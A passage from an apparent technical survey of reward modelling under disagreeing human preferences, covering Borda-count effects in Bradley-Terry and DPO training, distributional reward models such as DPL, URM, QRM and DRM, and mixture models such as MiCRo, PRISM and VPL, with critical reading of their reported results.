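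The Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was each group's second or third choice. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of those with no leaning. Moving 20% of the sampling probability between answers changed how often each appeared in the comparisons, and this changed which answer the Borda count ranked first.

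They chose this question as an illustration, so it isn't typical. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). No change in sampling would have altered the ranking for the other 80%. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. The Borda and average rankings also agreed for most questions, perhaps because the political groups often gave similar answers.

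This evidence about reward models is indirect because the survey respondents did not compare pairs of answers. The win rates come from a formula applied to the shares. Differences within a political group count as noise in this analysis, and a different grouping could produce more or fewer reversals.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model, but this doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a policy should earn a high reward $r$ without drifting too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The best policy gives response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

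$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

DPO replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with this expression. The constant cancels because only the gap between two responses matters, and training adjusts the policy $\pi$ directly. Because the loss is the same, the implicit voting rule is also the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the higher a response's Borda count (weighted by how often each rival appears), the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

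In the summary example, suppose the starting model writes all three lengths equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1. DPO would produce a policy that writes medium summaries about 36% of the time. The best policy for the average reward would write them less than 2% of the time.

They also tested a reward model and DPO on language-model data, with labels from three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the groups' average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and the DPO policy on 67.4%. Training only on labels that all three groups agreed on raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. Disagreement therefore explains some of the errors, but DPO's much lower accuracy must have other causes, since it persisted without disagreement in the labels.

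### When one score is enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons can rank responses by average utility if the differences between people's judgments behave like random noise that is independent for each response and has the same distribution for all of them. The noise must also meet a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. Random slips and changes of mood may roughly meet these conditions. Differences between groups usually don't, because someone who likes one long reply will probably like others, and some responses, such as one about the Pell Grant, divide people far more than others do.

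One score also works well if people differ only mildly. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 raises the chance of a win from 50% to 62%, and a gap of 1 raises it to 73%. For small gaps like these, the win rate rises nearly in proportion to the strength of the preference, so pooled comparisons come close to averaging. This doesn't hold for large gaps, since a gap of 4 raises the chance only to 98%. If every preference in the summary example were half as strong, the medium summary would win only 47.6% of its comparisons and rank last, as it does in the average.

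Developers sometimes want a shared standard even when people disagree. Shirali and colleagues mention cases in which a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. For example, if annotators disagree about whether a medicine is safe for children, a chatbot should not give each parent the answer that parent prefers. Developers also need a single policy if the system can't tell which kind of user it is serving.

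These are good reasons for a single policy, but they don't require training on a single pooled score. A developer could train a reward model for each group, average their scores, and then train one policy on the result. Shirali and colleagues suggest this as a practical alternative, although training and storing the models takes more compute and storage. It also requires enough labels from each group and a way to tell the groups apart, which anonymous comparisons don't provide.

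## Reward models that output a distribution of scores

A reward model can keep some of the disagreement in anonymous feedback by outputting a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. For the reply that the ten raters scored, the ideal output would assign 50% probability to a score of 0 and 50% to a score of 4. The form of a model's output and the data it learns from determine how close it can get to this ideal.

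### A mean and a variance

The simplest option is a bell curve for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this as one version of distributional preference learning (DPL), their remedy for hidden context. The network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each reply. To predict a comparison, the model imagines drawing one score from each curve. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so the probability that reply $A$ beats reply $B$ is

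$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area of a standard bell curve below a value. The loss is the usual negative logarithm. If every reply has the same $\sigma$, only the gap between the means matters, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. A large $\sigma$ pulls the predictions for that reply towards 50%. Against a reply that everyone scores 1, a reply with a mean of 2 wins 98% of the time if its $\sigma$ is 0.5, but only 69% of the time if its $\sigma$ is 2.

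Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, fit bell curves to ratings instead of comparisons. Their model, URM, has a separate mean and standard deviation for each attribute, such as helpfulness or coherence. The loss for a rating $R$ is that of a mixture density network with a single component, which apart from a constant is

$$\ln\sigma+\frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With enough ratings of similar replies, $\mu$ goes to their average and $\sigma$ to their standard deviation.

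For the ten raters, both are 2. The standard deviation shows that people differ, but not that they form two camps. Suppose five people rate another reply 1 and five rate it 3. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1. The mean and variance are the same if six people give a 2 and the other four give 0, 1, 3 and 4. There are two camps in the first case and a broad consensus with a few outliers in the second, but the model's output would be identical. (On a scale from 0 to 4, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 are possible only if everyone chose an extreme. Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed ends, so this doesn't help there.)

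The wrong shape also leads to wrong predictions. If people compare the reply that the ten raters disagreed about with one that everyone rates 3, half will prefer each reply. The bell curve predicts that only 31% will prefer the disputed one.

Lou and colleagues also tried a second loss, the squared distance between the rating and a score drawn from the curve. Averaged over the draws, this is $(\mu-R)^2+\sigma^2$. Any spread increases the loss, so training pushes $\sigma$ towards zero however much people disagree. This version still scored highest on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. It got 92.9, compared with 91.7 for the first loss and 92.0 for a model with no spread. Lou and colleagues partly credit the modelling of preferences as distributions, which is hard to believe because this loss discourages spread. Their other suggestion,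 that random noise during training makes the model more robust, seems more plausible. They use the first loss whenever they need the spread itself.

### Probabilities over score bins

The second version of DPL has a fixed list of possible scores, and the network gives each one a probability. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten scores, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that replies $A$ and $B$ have the $i$th score, the predicted share of people who prefer $A$ is

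$$P(A \succ B)=\sum_{i>j}p_i\,q_j+\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\,q_i.$$

The second sum splits ties evenly, and the loss is again the negative logarithm. With bins at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, this model can represent the ten raters exactly, and it correctly predicts an even split against a reply that everyone rates 3. Two camps become indistinguishable only if their scores fall into the same bin.

Both versions treat the scores of the two replies as independent, although the same person judges both. Suppose half of the people score two long replies 3 and 4, and the other half, who dislike long replies, score them 0 and 1. Everyone prefers the second reply. But independent draws from the correct distributions would favour it only 75% of the time, so the model has to output something other than people's actual scores to fit the comparisons. (Even without this problem, comparisons don't generally determine the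 means and variances of bell curves.)

DPRM, a model that Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, also uses bins. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, says that it trains on preference data with an optimal transport loss, a type of loss that includes the Wasserstein distance. For bins a distance $d$ apart, that distance equals

$$d\sum_k |P_k-Q_k|,$$

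where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the total probabilities up to bin $k$ in the two distributions. Unlike cross-entropy, such a loss penalises a near miss less than a distant one.

### Detecting mixed objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, in which the model couldn't tell which standard an annotator had applied. They wanted to know whether the spread of the scores would reveal that something was missing. For this they calculated the share of the variation in scores that the replies themselves explain:

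$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+E[\sigma^2]}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$ is the variance of the mean scores across replies, and $E[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance within each reply's score distribution. If the text of a reply fully determined its score, $r^2$ would be 1.

| Training data | $r^2$, bell curves | $r^2$, bins |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
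| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the objectives lowered $r^2$ for both kinds of output. But a value of 0.53 came from mixed objectives with one kind of output and from a single objective with the other, so a developer would need a similar dataset with a single known standard to interpret the number. Careless annotators would also lower $r^2$, as would a network that misses relevant features of the replies. The single-objective models were trained on each comparison twice and the mixed ones only once, which might account for some of the gap.

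They then used the distributions to avoid harmful replies. They scored each reply by its 1% quantile, the value that only 1% of its distribution lies below, instead of its mean. For a bell curve, this is $\mu-2.33\sigma$. The ten raters' reply would score −2.7, while a reply that everyone rates 2 would still score 2. The table gives the results for models trained on both objectives.

| Score used | Harmful reply scored higher | More helpful reply scored higher, ordinary prompts |
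|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Bins, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Bins, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution didn't help by itself. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 47 of 187 cases. Judged by their means, the distributional models did so more often, in 60 cases with bins and 57 with bell curves. Penalising spread reduced those counts to 25 and 38, though the bell-curve model's advantage over the ordinary model could be luck. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on these scores, so the results describe only the reward models.

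The penalty worked because the two objectives tend to conflict on the harmful replies to these prompts. It would also lower the score of a joke that only half the audience loves.

### A grid of quantiles

Dorka's Quantile Reward Model (QRM) doesn't need bins. It predicts the rating below which 5% of ratings fall, then 10%, and so on up to 95%. For the quantile at a share $\tau$, the loss of a prediction $q$ on a rating $R$ is

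$$L_\tau=\begin{cases}\tau\,(R-q) & \text{if } R\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-R) & \text{if } R<q.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=0.9$, the loss weights each point by which a rating exceeds $q$ nine times as heavily as each point by which it falls short. Training therefore raises $q$ until only about 10% of ratings are above it. For the ten raters, the nine quantiles below 50% go to 0 and the nine above go to 4. The median can be anywhere in between, as with absolute error. The grid therefore shows two groups of raters clearly, wherever they are on the scale. It can miss a group with less than 5% of the people, and Wang and colleagues point out that the predicted quantiles can also cross, for example with the 40% quantile above the 50% quantile.

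QRM keeps a language model with 8 billion parameters fixed and trains a linear layer for each of 19 quantiles of each of 19 attributes. Another network reads the prompt and gives each attribute $m$ a weight $g_m$. The final quantiles are weighted averages:

$$Q(\tau)=\sum_m g_m\,Q_m(\tau).$$

QRM averages the attributes' quantiles, which does not produce a mixture of their distributions, although Dorka calls it one. Suppose everyone gives a reply 4 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two attributes have equal weights. A mixture would put half the probability at 0 and half at 4. Averaging the quantiles puts all of it at 2, as if everyone found the reply middling. The averaging gives the right distribution of people's weighted totals if the same people are the harshest on every attribute. QRM can therefore preserve disagreement about one attribute, but it hides conflicts between attributes,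 such as the one between helpfulness and harmlessness that DPL detected.

QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting annotations better, but the benchmark has about 3,000 pairs, so a gap of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

In another experiment, Dorka trained one chatbot on QRM's mean score and another on the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the quantiles $r$, which penalises low scores heavily. The second chatbot's replies had higher 5% to 25% quantiles and about the same mean. Dorka used QRM for both training and evaluation, so we don't know whether people would have found fewer terrible replies from the second chatbot than from the first.

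### Samples from a diffusion model

The most flexible output so far is a set of samples. Diffusion Reward Models, from September 2026, generate scores with the diffusion method used for robot actions. Wang and colleagues argue that any fixed form, whether a bell curve, bins or quantiles, limits the distributions a reward model can represent.

Their model (DRM) has two parts. The first is FsfairX, an existing reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, which they keep fixed and use without its scoring layer to turn a prompt and reply into a list of numbers $h$. The second is a small network with 12 million parameters, which learns to remove noise from scores. For an example with ratings $r_0$, training draws random noise $\varepsilon$ and a noise level $t$, and mixes them:

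$$r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. The small network predicts $\varepsilon$ from $r_t$, $t$ and $h$, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. The main version was trained on 569,000 examples with up to 19 attributes. Most attributes are missing from any given example, and the loss skips those.

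To score a reply, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Doing this 32 times in parallel gives 32 samples, from which a developer can calculate a mean, a spread or any quantile. Scoring one reply takes 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for FsfairX itself.

A second version learns from 273,000 comparisons. These have no ratings, so the researchers assign artificial targets of 0.5 to the preferred reply and −0.5 to the rejected one. They also add a Bradley-Terry loss on the denoised scores, with a weight of 0.5.

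These targets can create two peaks in the score distribution even when people agree. Suppose everyone agrees that a reply is average. It beats the worse replies and loses to the better ones, so its target is +0.5 about half the time and −0.5 the other half. The comparisons below with people's ratings all use the version trained on ratings.

### How well the samples match people's ratings

Wang and colleagues compared DRM's samples with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, where 43% of replies had helpfulness ratings at least 2 points apart. One baseline gave every reply the same global distribution of ratings, and the pointwise baseline gave each reply a single value. In this comparison, lower numbers are better.

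| Prediction | Helpfulness: Wasserstein | Helpfulness: Jensen-Shannon | Correctness: Wasserstein | Correctness: Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRM | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.846 | 0.251 |
| Global distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.019 | 0.224 |
| Pointwise | 1.032 | 0.254 | 0.995 | 0.415 |

DRM was best on both measures for helpfulness. For correctness, it had the best Wasserstein distance but a worse Jensen-Shannon divergence than the global distribution, which ignores the reply. The two measures can differ because Wasserstein distance is smaller when the predicted scores are closer to the actual ones, even if they don't match exactly. A model that predicts each reply's average fairly well and adds some spread will do well on it, even if the shape of its distribution is wrong.

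The comparison lacks a baseline that predicts the average score accurately but uses the same spread for every reply, such as a bell curve of fixed width centered on an ordinary reward model's score. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of DRM's advantage comes from predicting which replies people disagree about and how much from predicting which replies are good.

The researchers tested more directly whether DRM produces separate peaks where people disagree. They rounded the samples to the rating scale and called an output multimodal if the samples fell into separated regions. The output was multimodal for 63.2% of the replies that had both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 37.6% of the replies whose ratings were at most 1 point apart.

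The difference is real but not very useful for predicting disagreement on individual replies. Outputs were multimodal for 55.5% of replies with ratings at least 2 points apart. A multimodal output therefore raises the probability of such a gap from 43% to about 53%. Nearly half of multimodal outputs are for replies on which the raters almost agreed. Some of these may not be mistakes, since three to five raters can agree by chance when the wider population doesn't.

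DRM's samples may also not follow the distribution the model learned. At each denoising step, DRM makes one prediction with the text and one without it, and exaggerates the difference between them by a factor called the guidance scale. A scale of 1 means no exaggeration and should give samples from the learned distribution, but the default is 7. Setting the scale to 1 lowered accuracy on RewardBench v2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 65.6% to 57.6%. Using 100 denoising steps instead of ten, which should follow the learned process more exactly, reduced it to 49.4%. The settings that should reproduce the learned distribution most faithfully therefore rank replies less accurately, and some of the peaks may come from the exaggeration.

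### Benchmark scores and rejected decisions

DRM averaged 66.2 over six benchmark scores, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, 64.1 for QRM and 66.1 for URM. Wang and colleagues say that ArmoRM and QRM use the same data and underlying language model as DRM. This is doubtful for QRM, because their table lists "QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2", while FsfairX is based on Llama 3. The original version of QRM, which they don't list, did start from FsfairX.

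FsfairX's single score averaged 64.3, so replacing its scoring layer with DRM and training on more data raised the average by about 2 points. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, RMB, where DRM scored 78.0 and FsfairX 70.2. Without RMB, the averages are 63.9 for DRM, 63.1 for FsfairX, 64.7 for QRM and 66.1 for URM.

Even the RMB result may be partly an artefact. DRM's 78.0 is its score for choosing between two replies, but many of the baselines' scores come from another paper and may average this format with RMB's other one, choosing the best of several replies. GPT-4o did better than DRM on that second format (66.1 against 63.8), although it is 4 points behind DRM in the main table. If the borrowed scores are averages, DRM's comparable score would be about 71, hardly better than FsfairX's.

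They also trained chatbots with each reward model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the chatbot trained with DRM scored 74.8, compared with 73.6 for FsfairX and 71.5 for ArmoRM. DRM's reward in this experiment was the mean of its samples, so the gain, if it is real, doesn't come from using the distribution.

Two other experiments did use it. In the first, DRM could decline to choose between two replies. Its uncertainty was $1-|2p-1|$, where $p$ is the probability that a score sampled for one reply exceeds a score sampled for the other. This is 0 when one reply always scores higher and 1 when each is equally likely to score higher. When DRM declined the 30% most uncertain decisions, its accuracy on RMB's pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, a similar rule raised accuracy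 by 2.8 points on average.

These gains are useful, but an ordinary reward model can also decline to choose when two scores are close. That would probably raise its accuracy too, since close calls are usually harder. The researchers didn't compare the two approaches, so it is unclear how much the distribution contributes to the gains.

In the second experiment, the system had to choose every time. It ranked replies by a lower confidence bound, the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. This was better than ranking by the mean in all nine settings, but by at most 0.38 percentage points. On the checkable tasks, the largest gain was 0.18 points.

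### Learning a distribution from one rating per reply

Most of the data for these models has one rating per reply and attribute, so the models have to pool ratings across similar replies, as classifiers do. If ten nearly identical replies get five ratings of 0 and five of 4, a model will learn that people are evenly split between 0 and 4 on such replies.

The two peaks can also appear when nobody disagrees. Suppose the replies are computer programs, and everyone would rate the five that contain a bug 0 and the others 4. If the language model's list of numbers $h$ doesn't reflect the bug, the training data look exactly as they would if people disagreed, and the model learns the same two peaks. The model learns the spread of ratings among replies it can't tell apart. Disagreement, careless ratings and differences between replies that are missing from $h$ all contribute to that spread, and a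 more flexible output doesn't separate them.

This could explain many of DRM's multimodal outputs for replies on which raters nearly agreed. URM shows a similar pattern. Lou and colleagues used arithmetic problems as an example of unfamiliar material, and URM's scores were much more spread out on them. People rarely disagree about whether a sum is right, so the extra spread probably reflects the model's inability to judge the answers.

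Combined ratings cause the opposite problem. URM learned from HelpSteer2, whose original release had only one combined score per attribute. Suppose half of a population would rate a certain kind of reply 0 and the other half would rate it 4. If five random people from that population rate each such reply and the dataset keeps only their average, about 63% of the averages will be 1.6 or 2.4, and only 6% will be 0 or 4. Any of the models above would learn a peak in the middle from this data.

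A third difficulty is that about half of the examples in the collection that DRM and QRM used come from UltraFeedback and CodeUltraFeedback, which were rated by language models. A spread learned from those ratings may be largely unrelated to disagreement among people. As future work, Dorka suggests training directly on conflicting labels for the same reply. That would be a fairer test of these models, since the ratings of a single reply can't differ because of a bug that only some replies have.

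### Ensembles and posteriors

Other methods also attach a range to each score, but the range represents model uncertainty. The most common method is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on similar data. If their scores for a reply differ, the data didn't determine the score well.

The two ranges can differ completely for the same reply. If three ordinary networks learn from plenty of ratings like those of the ten raters, they will all output 2, and the ensemble will show no uncertainty even though the reply divides people as sharply as possible. For a reply in a language that was rare in training, the networks might output 0, 2 and 4 even though every speaker of the language would rate it 3.

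A Bayesian reward model replaces the handful of networks with a posterior, which assigns a probability to every scoring function that might explain the data. With more relevant data, the posterior concentrates on fewer functions. *RewardUQ* (2026) combines several such methods in a framework where a model outputs an upper and a lower bound for the true score of each reply. If reply $A$'s score is between 1 and 2 and reply $B$'s is between 0 and 0.5, the gap is between 0.5 and 2, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives $A$ a 62% to 88% chance of being preferred. More comparisons bring the bounds closer together. If people were evenly split between two replies, the bounds on this probability would approach 50%, and no uncertainty would remain that the replies have equal scores.

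A developer can represent both kinds of uncertainty with an ensemble of distributional models. If model $k$ predicts a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the total variance is

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{average}(\sigma_k^2)}_{\text{spread within each model}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_k)}_{\text{difference between models}}.$$

If three reward models predict mean scores of 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the variance within each model is 1 and the variance between their means is 0.67. Only the variance between the means estimates model uncertainty.

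Lou and colleagues built an ensemble of three URMs, whose scores differed more on the arithmetic problems than on ordinary text. They mostly treat both kinds of uncertainty as a sign that a score is unreliable. In one experiment, GPT-4 preferred the replies of a chatbot trained with URM's scores to the original chatbot's 60.2% of the time. Penalising replies whose scores had a large spread raised that figure. The penalty makes sense if the spread comes from unfamiliar material. But if it comes from real disagreement, the penalty teaches the chatbot to avoid replies that some people want, and collecting more data won't fix this.

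Agreement within an ensemble is also weaker evidence of a correct score than it seems. The three URMs started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same ratings, so if that language model fails to detect a bug, all three may confidently give the faulty program a high score.

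## Mixtures of reward models and user-specific rewards

Like a label distribution, a distribution of scores doesn't record who gave which answer. If the ten raters split evenly on each of two replies, a distributional reward model outputs the same two peaks for both, whether the same five people or different ones gave each reply a 4. A model with two complete reward functions can represent the difference, because one function gives both replies high scores in the first case, and each function gives a high score to only one reply in the second. Such a model can use a person's rating of one reply to predict their rating of the other.

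Several reward functions are different from one reward function with several peaks. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) mentions a user who likes both aggressive and timid driving but not a style in between, which can cause an accident. One function with two peaks can describe that user, but it takes two functions to describe a population in which some people want only aggressive driving and others only timid driving.

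### Fitting a mixture by expectation-maximisation

The simplest version is a mixture of $K$ Bradley-Terry models. If a share $w_k$ of people follow the reward function $r_k$, the probability that a random person prefers reply $A$ to reply $B$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\sigma\bigl(r_k(x,A)-r_k(x,B)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A single reward model trained on the same data can only approximate this weighted average, as *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) shows.

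Nobody knows in advance which person follows which reward function. The EM algorithm, which also fits Dawid and Skene's model, can estimate these assignments together with the functions. It starts with $K$ reward models that differ at random, then alternates between two steps.

The first step assigns each annotator to the components in proportion to how well they fit. If component $k$ gives the annotator's $i$th choice a probability of $p_{k,i}$, its responsibility for that annotator is

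$$\gamma_k=\frac{w_k\prod_i p_{k,i}}{\sum_{j} w_j\prod_i p_{j,i}}.$$

The second step retrains each component's reward model on all annotators' comparisons, multiplying each annotator's loss by the component's responsibility for that annotator. The new $w_k$ is the average responsibility of component $k$ across annotators.

For example, a mixture might have one component that favours brisk advice, with a weight of 60%, and another that favours sympathy, with a weight of 40%. An annotator makes three choices, to which the brisk component assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the sympathetic component 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Multiplying each component's three probabilities together and then by its weight gives 0.259 for the brisk component and 0.042 for the sympathetic one, so the brisk component gets 86% of the responsibility for this annotator. In the next step, the annotator's choices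 are weighted by 0.86 when training the brisk component and by 0.14 when training the sympathetic one.

If the dataset doesn't record who made each choice, the algorithm has to assign the three comparisons separately and can't use the fact that one person made all three. The brisk component then gets 82% of the first comparison, 71% of the second and 56% of the third. Hard clustering, a simpler variant, gives all the weight to the best-fitting component. Shen and colleagues list *MaxMin-RLHF* as using it.

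EM never makes the fit worse from one round to the next, but different starting points can lead to different solutions. Even the best-fitting groups may not be the true ones, depending on what the data contain.

### Rankings of robot movements

An early version of this idea comes from robotics. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top one has some space but holds cooked meals, and the bottom one has plenty of space but holds toys. People disagree about the best shelf, so a robot that learns a single reward from everyone's feedback is likely to fail.

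They ask people to rank several movements instead of comparing two, because pairs aren't always enough to separate the reward functions. In their model, a person picks a favourite with a probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the movement's reward, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. With several reward functions, the probability of ranking $a_1,\dots,a_n$ in that order is

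$$\sum_{m} w_m\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{R_m(a_i)}}{\sum_{j\ge i}e^{R_m(a_j)}}.$$

Suppose one reward function assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to the top, bottom and middle shelves, and an equally common one assigns 0, 1 and 2. People who follow the first function rank the shelves top, bottom, middle 49% of the time, and people who follow the second do so 2.4% of the time. Seeing one such ranking therefore raises the probability that the person follows the first function from 50% to 95%. The most informative comparison of two shelves would raise it only to 88%.

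If people choose as the model assumes, the method can recover up to $\lfloor (n-2)/2\rfloor!$ reward functions from unlimited rankings of $n$ movements each. Rankings of six movements are therefore enough for two functions, and rankings of eight are enough for up to six. This is a guarantee, so shorter rankings may sometimes be enough.

Myers and colleagues keep a probability distribution over possible reward functions and weights instead of using EM. They draw samples from it to choose the next question with the greatest expected information. They tested this on a lunar landing game and a real Fetch robot, and collected rankings from real people with different preferences. They report that their method needed less data than the methods they adapted for comparison.

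They also decided against a separate reward function for each person, partly because that would need more data and because people aren't consistent. A driver who is usually timid may drive aggressively when in a hurry. Each component in their model therefore represents a way of judging, and the same person may use different ones at different times.

### MiCRo's prompt-dependent weights

In MiCRo, which Shen and colleagues propose for chatbots, the weights depend on the prompt. A small network called a router takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each component reward function, so a question about tax law and a request for a limerick can get different weights. The components are linear layers ("heads") on top of a fixed reward model with 3 billion parameters.

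MiCRo trains by gradient descent rather than EM, but the gradient contains the same responsibilities, so each comparison mainly trains the heads that already fit it best. An extra loss term pushes the weights to be more equal, to keep one head from dominating.

The prompt alone doesn't reveal what a particular user wants. In a second stage, MiCRo therefore adds a sentence of context to the prompt, such as a request for clear and easy-to-follow instructions, and retrains the router on about 50 labelled comparisons for each kind of context. The router's target for head $k$ is

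$$\frac{w_k\,e^{-L_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-L_j/\tau}},$$

where $L_k$ is the head's loss on the comparison. With $\tau=1$, this is exactly EM's assignment step. If two equally weighted heads give the person's choice probabilities of 80% and 70%, the targets are 53% and 47%. But Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which gives practically all the weight to the first head. The second stage is therefore close to winner-takes-all training.

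The MiCRo paper reports tests on HelpSteer2 and on RPR, a dataset in which each comparison comes with a criterion such as clarity or humour. Each "user" in these tests is an RPR criterion or a HelpSteer2 rating attribute, not a person. For example, the verbosity "user" always chooses the reply with the higher verbosity rating. The table shows the average accuracy across these users.

| Method | Extra information | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
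|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | None | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | None | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| Hypothesis reweighting | 16 labelled test examples per attribute | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | Ratings of separate attributes | 71.1% | 84.0% |
| MiCRo | Context and 50 examples per attribute | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| MiCRo's heads with hypothesis reweighting | 16 labelled test examples per attribute | 78.8% | 89.7% |

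MiCRo's 16-point lead over the single reward model on RPR greatly overstates its advantage. The training data excluded pairs on which all the attributes agreed, so the single model learned almost entirely from contradictory labels. When both were trained on a general collection of about 700,000 comparisons instead, MiCRo scored 81.1% on the same RPR test and the single model scored 80.0%. Training on HelpSteer2 gave a larger lead, 81.3% against 77.5%.

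The row for fixed weights also looks doubtful. Its nine RPR scores are identical to those in another table for a mixture trained on HelpSteer2, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

The heads learned different standards. One of the ten heads trained on RPR was right on all the clarity comparisons and 96% of those about factual accuracy, but on only 28% of those about linguistic creativity. Another was right on 95% of the creativity comparisons and 21% of those about scientific rigour. Picking the best head for each attribute gives an average accuracy of 92.1% on RPR. This figure is optimistic because the heads are picked using the test results, but it suggests that the router often fails to select the best head.

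### PRISM's uncertain experts

*PRISM*, a paper by Zhou, Ni and colleagues from the 2026 ACL conference on computational linguistics, describes a mixture of reward models in which each component, called an expert, outputs a mean score and a standard deviation. The paper is unrelated to the robotics paper of the same name mentioned earlier and to the PRISM dataset of human feedback that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024.

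In the first stage, all experts have equal weights. If an expert's mean score for the preferred reply is higher by $d$, and its standard deviations for the two replies are $s_A$ and $s_B$, it gives the person's choice a probability of about

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}(s_A^2+s_B^2)}}\right).$$

With $d=-2$, the expert gives the wrong reply a higher mean score. If its standard deviations are 0.3, the chosen reply gets a probability of 13%, and the loss is 2.07. Raising them to 3 increases the probability to 33% and lowers the loss to 1.11. An expert that keeps getting a certain kind of comparison wrong can therefore reduce its loss by increasing its standard deviations. This also shrinks the gradient on its mean scores, which leaves those comparisons to other experts.

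Zhou and colleagues say that the standard deviation measures model uncertainty. They found that it was 25% higher on an unfamiliar benchmark than on HelpSteer2, which fits that interpretation. But their derivation shows that it also grows when labels contradict the expert. If the people who follow one expert disagree with each other, more data won't shrink that expert's standard deviation.

In the second stage, the experts stay fixed and a router learns to weight them. To predict a comparison, PRISM considers every pairing of experts, with one scoring the first reply and the other scoring the second. This loses much of the benefit of having complete reward functions. Suppose one expert scores two replies 4 and 3, and an equally weighted one scores them 1 and 0. Both prefer the first reply, but PRISM predicts that it wins only about 75% of the time, because one of the four pairings compares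 the second expert's 1 with the first expert's 3. Adding 3 to all of the second expert's scores would bring the prediction close to 100%. The first stage doesn't determine that constant, because it compares each expert's scores only with each other.

PRISM still scored slightly higher than MiCRo, with 79.1% on HelpSteer2 and 83.2% on RPR. The "users" were again attributes rather than people. On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, PRISM scored 72.9%, compared with 70.8% for MiCRo and 68.6% for a single reward model.

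Zhou and colleagues also trained three chatbots with these rewards. According to a language model acting as judge, the chatbots trained on a single score improved at first and then deteriorated sharply, while those trained on PRISM's distributions kept their gains. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the chatbots scored 3.8, 6.6 and 20.2 with the distributional reward, compared with 2.3, 4.1 and 19.1 with the single score. The source of the gains is unclear because the experiments presumably didn't use the reward formula as printed. That formula squares the difference between the chatbot's reply and a reference reply, so a much worse reply would receive as much reward as a much better one.

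### A vector for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each user by a vector $z$, similar to an annotator embedding, so variational preference learning (VPL) doesn't need a fixed number of groups. An encoder network takes a few of the user's comparisons, $C$, and outputs a Gaussian distribution $q(z\mid C)$ over the vectors that might describe the user. The reward model then takes a reply and a vector drawn from this distribution, and outputs the reply's score for that user.

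Both networks train together. Each training example takes some of a user's comparisons as $C$ and another comparison by the same user, with choice $y$ between $A$ and $B$. Training maximises the average of

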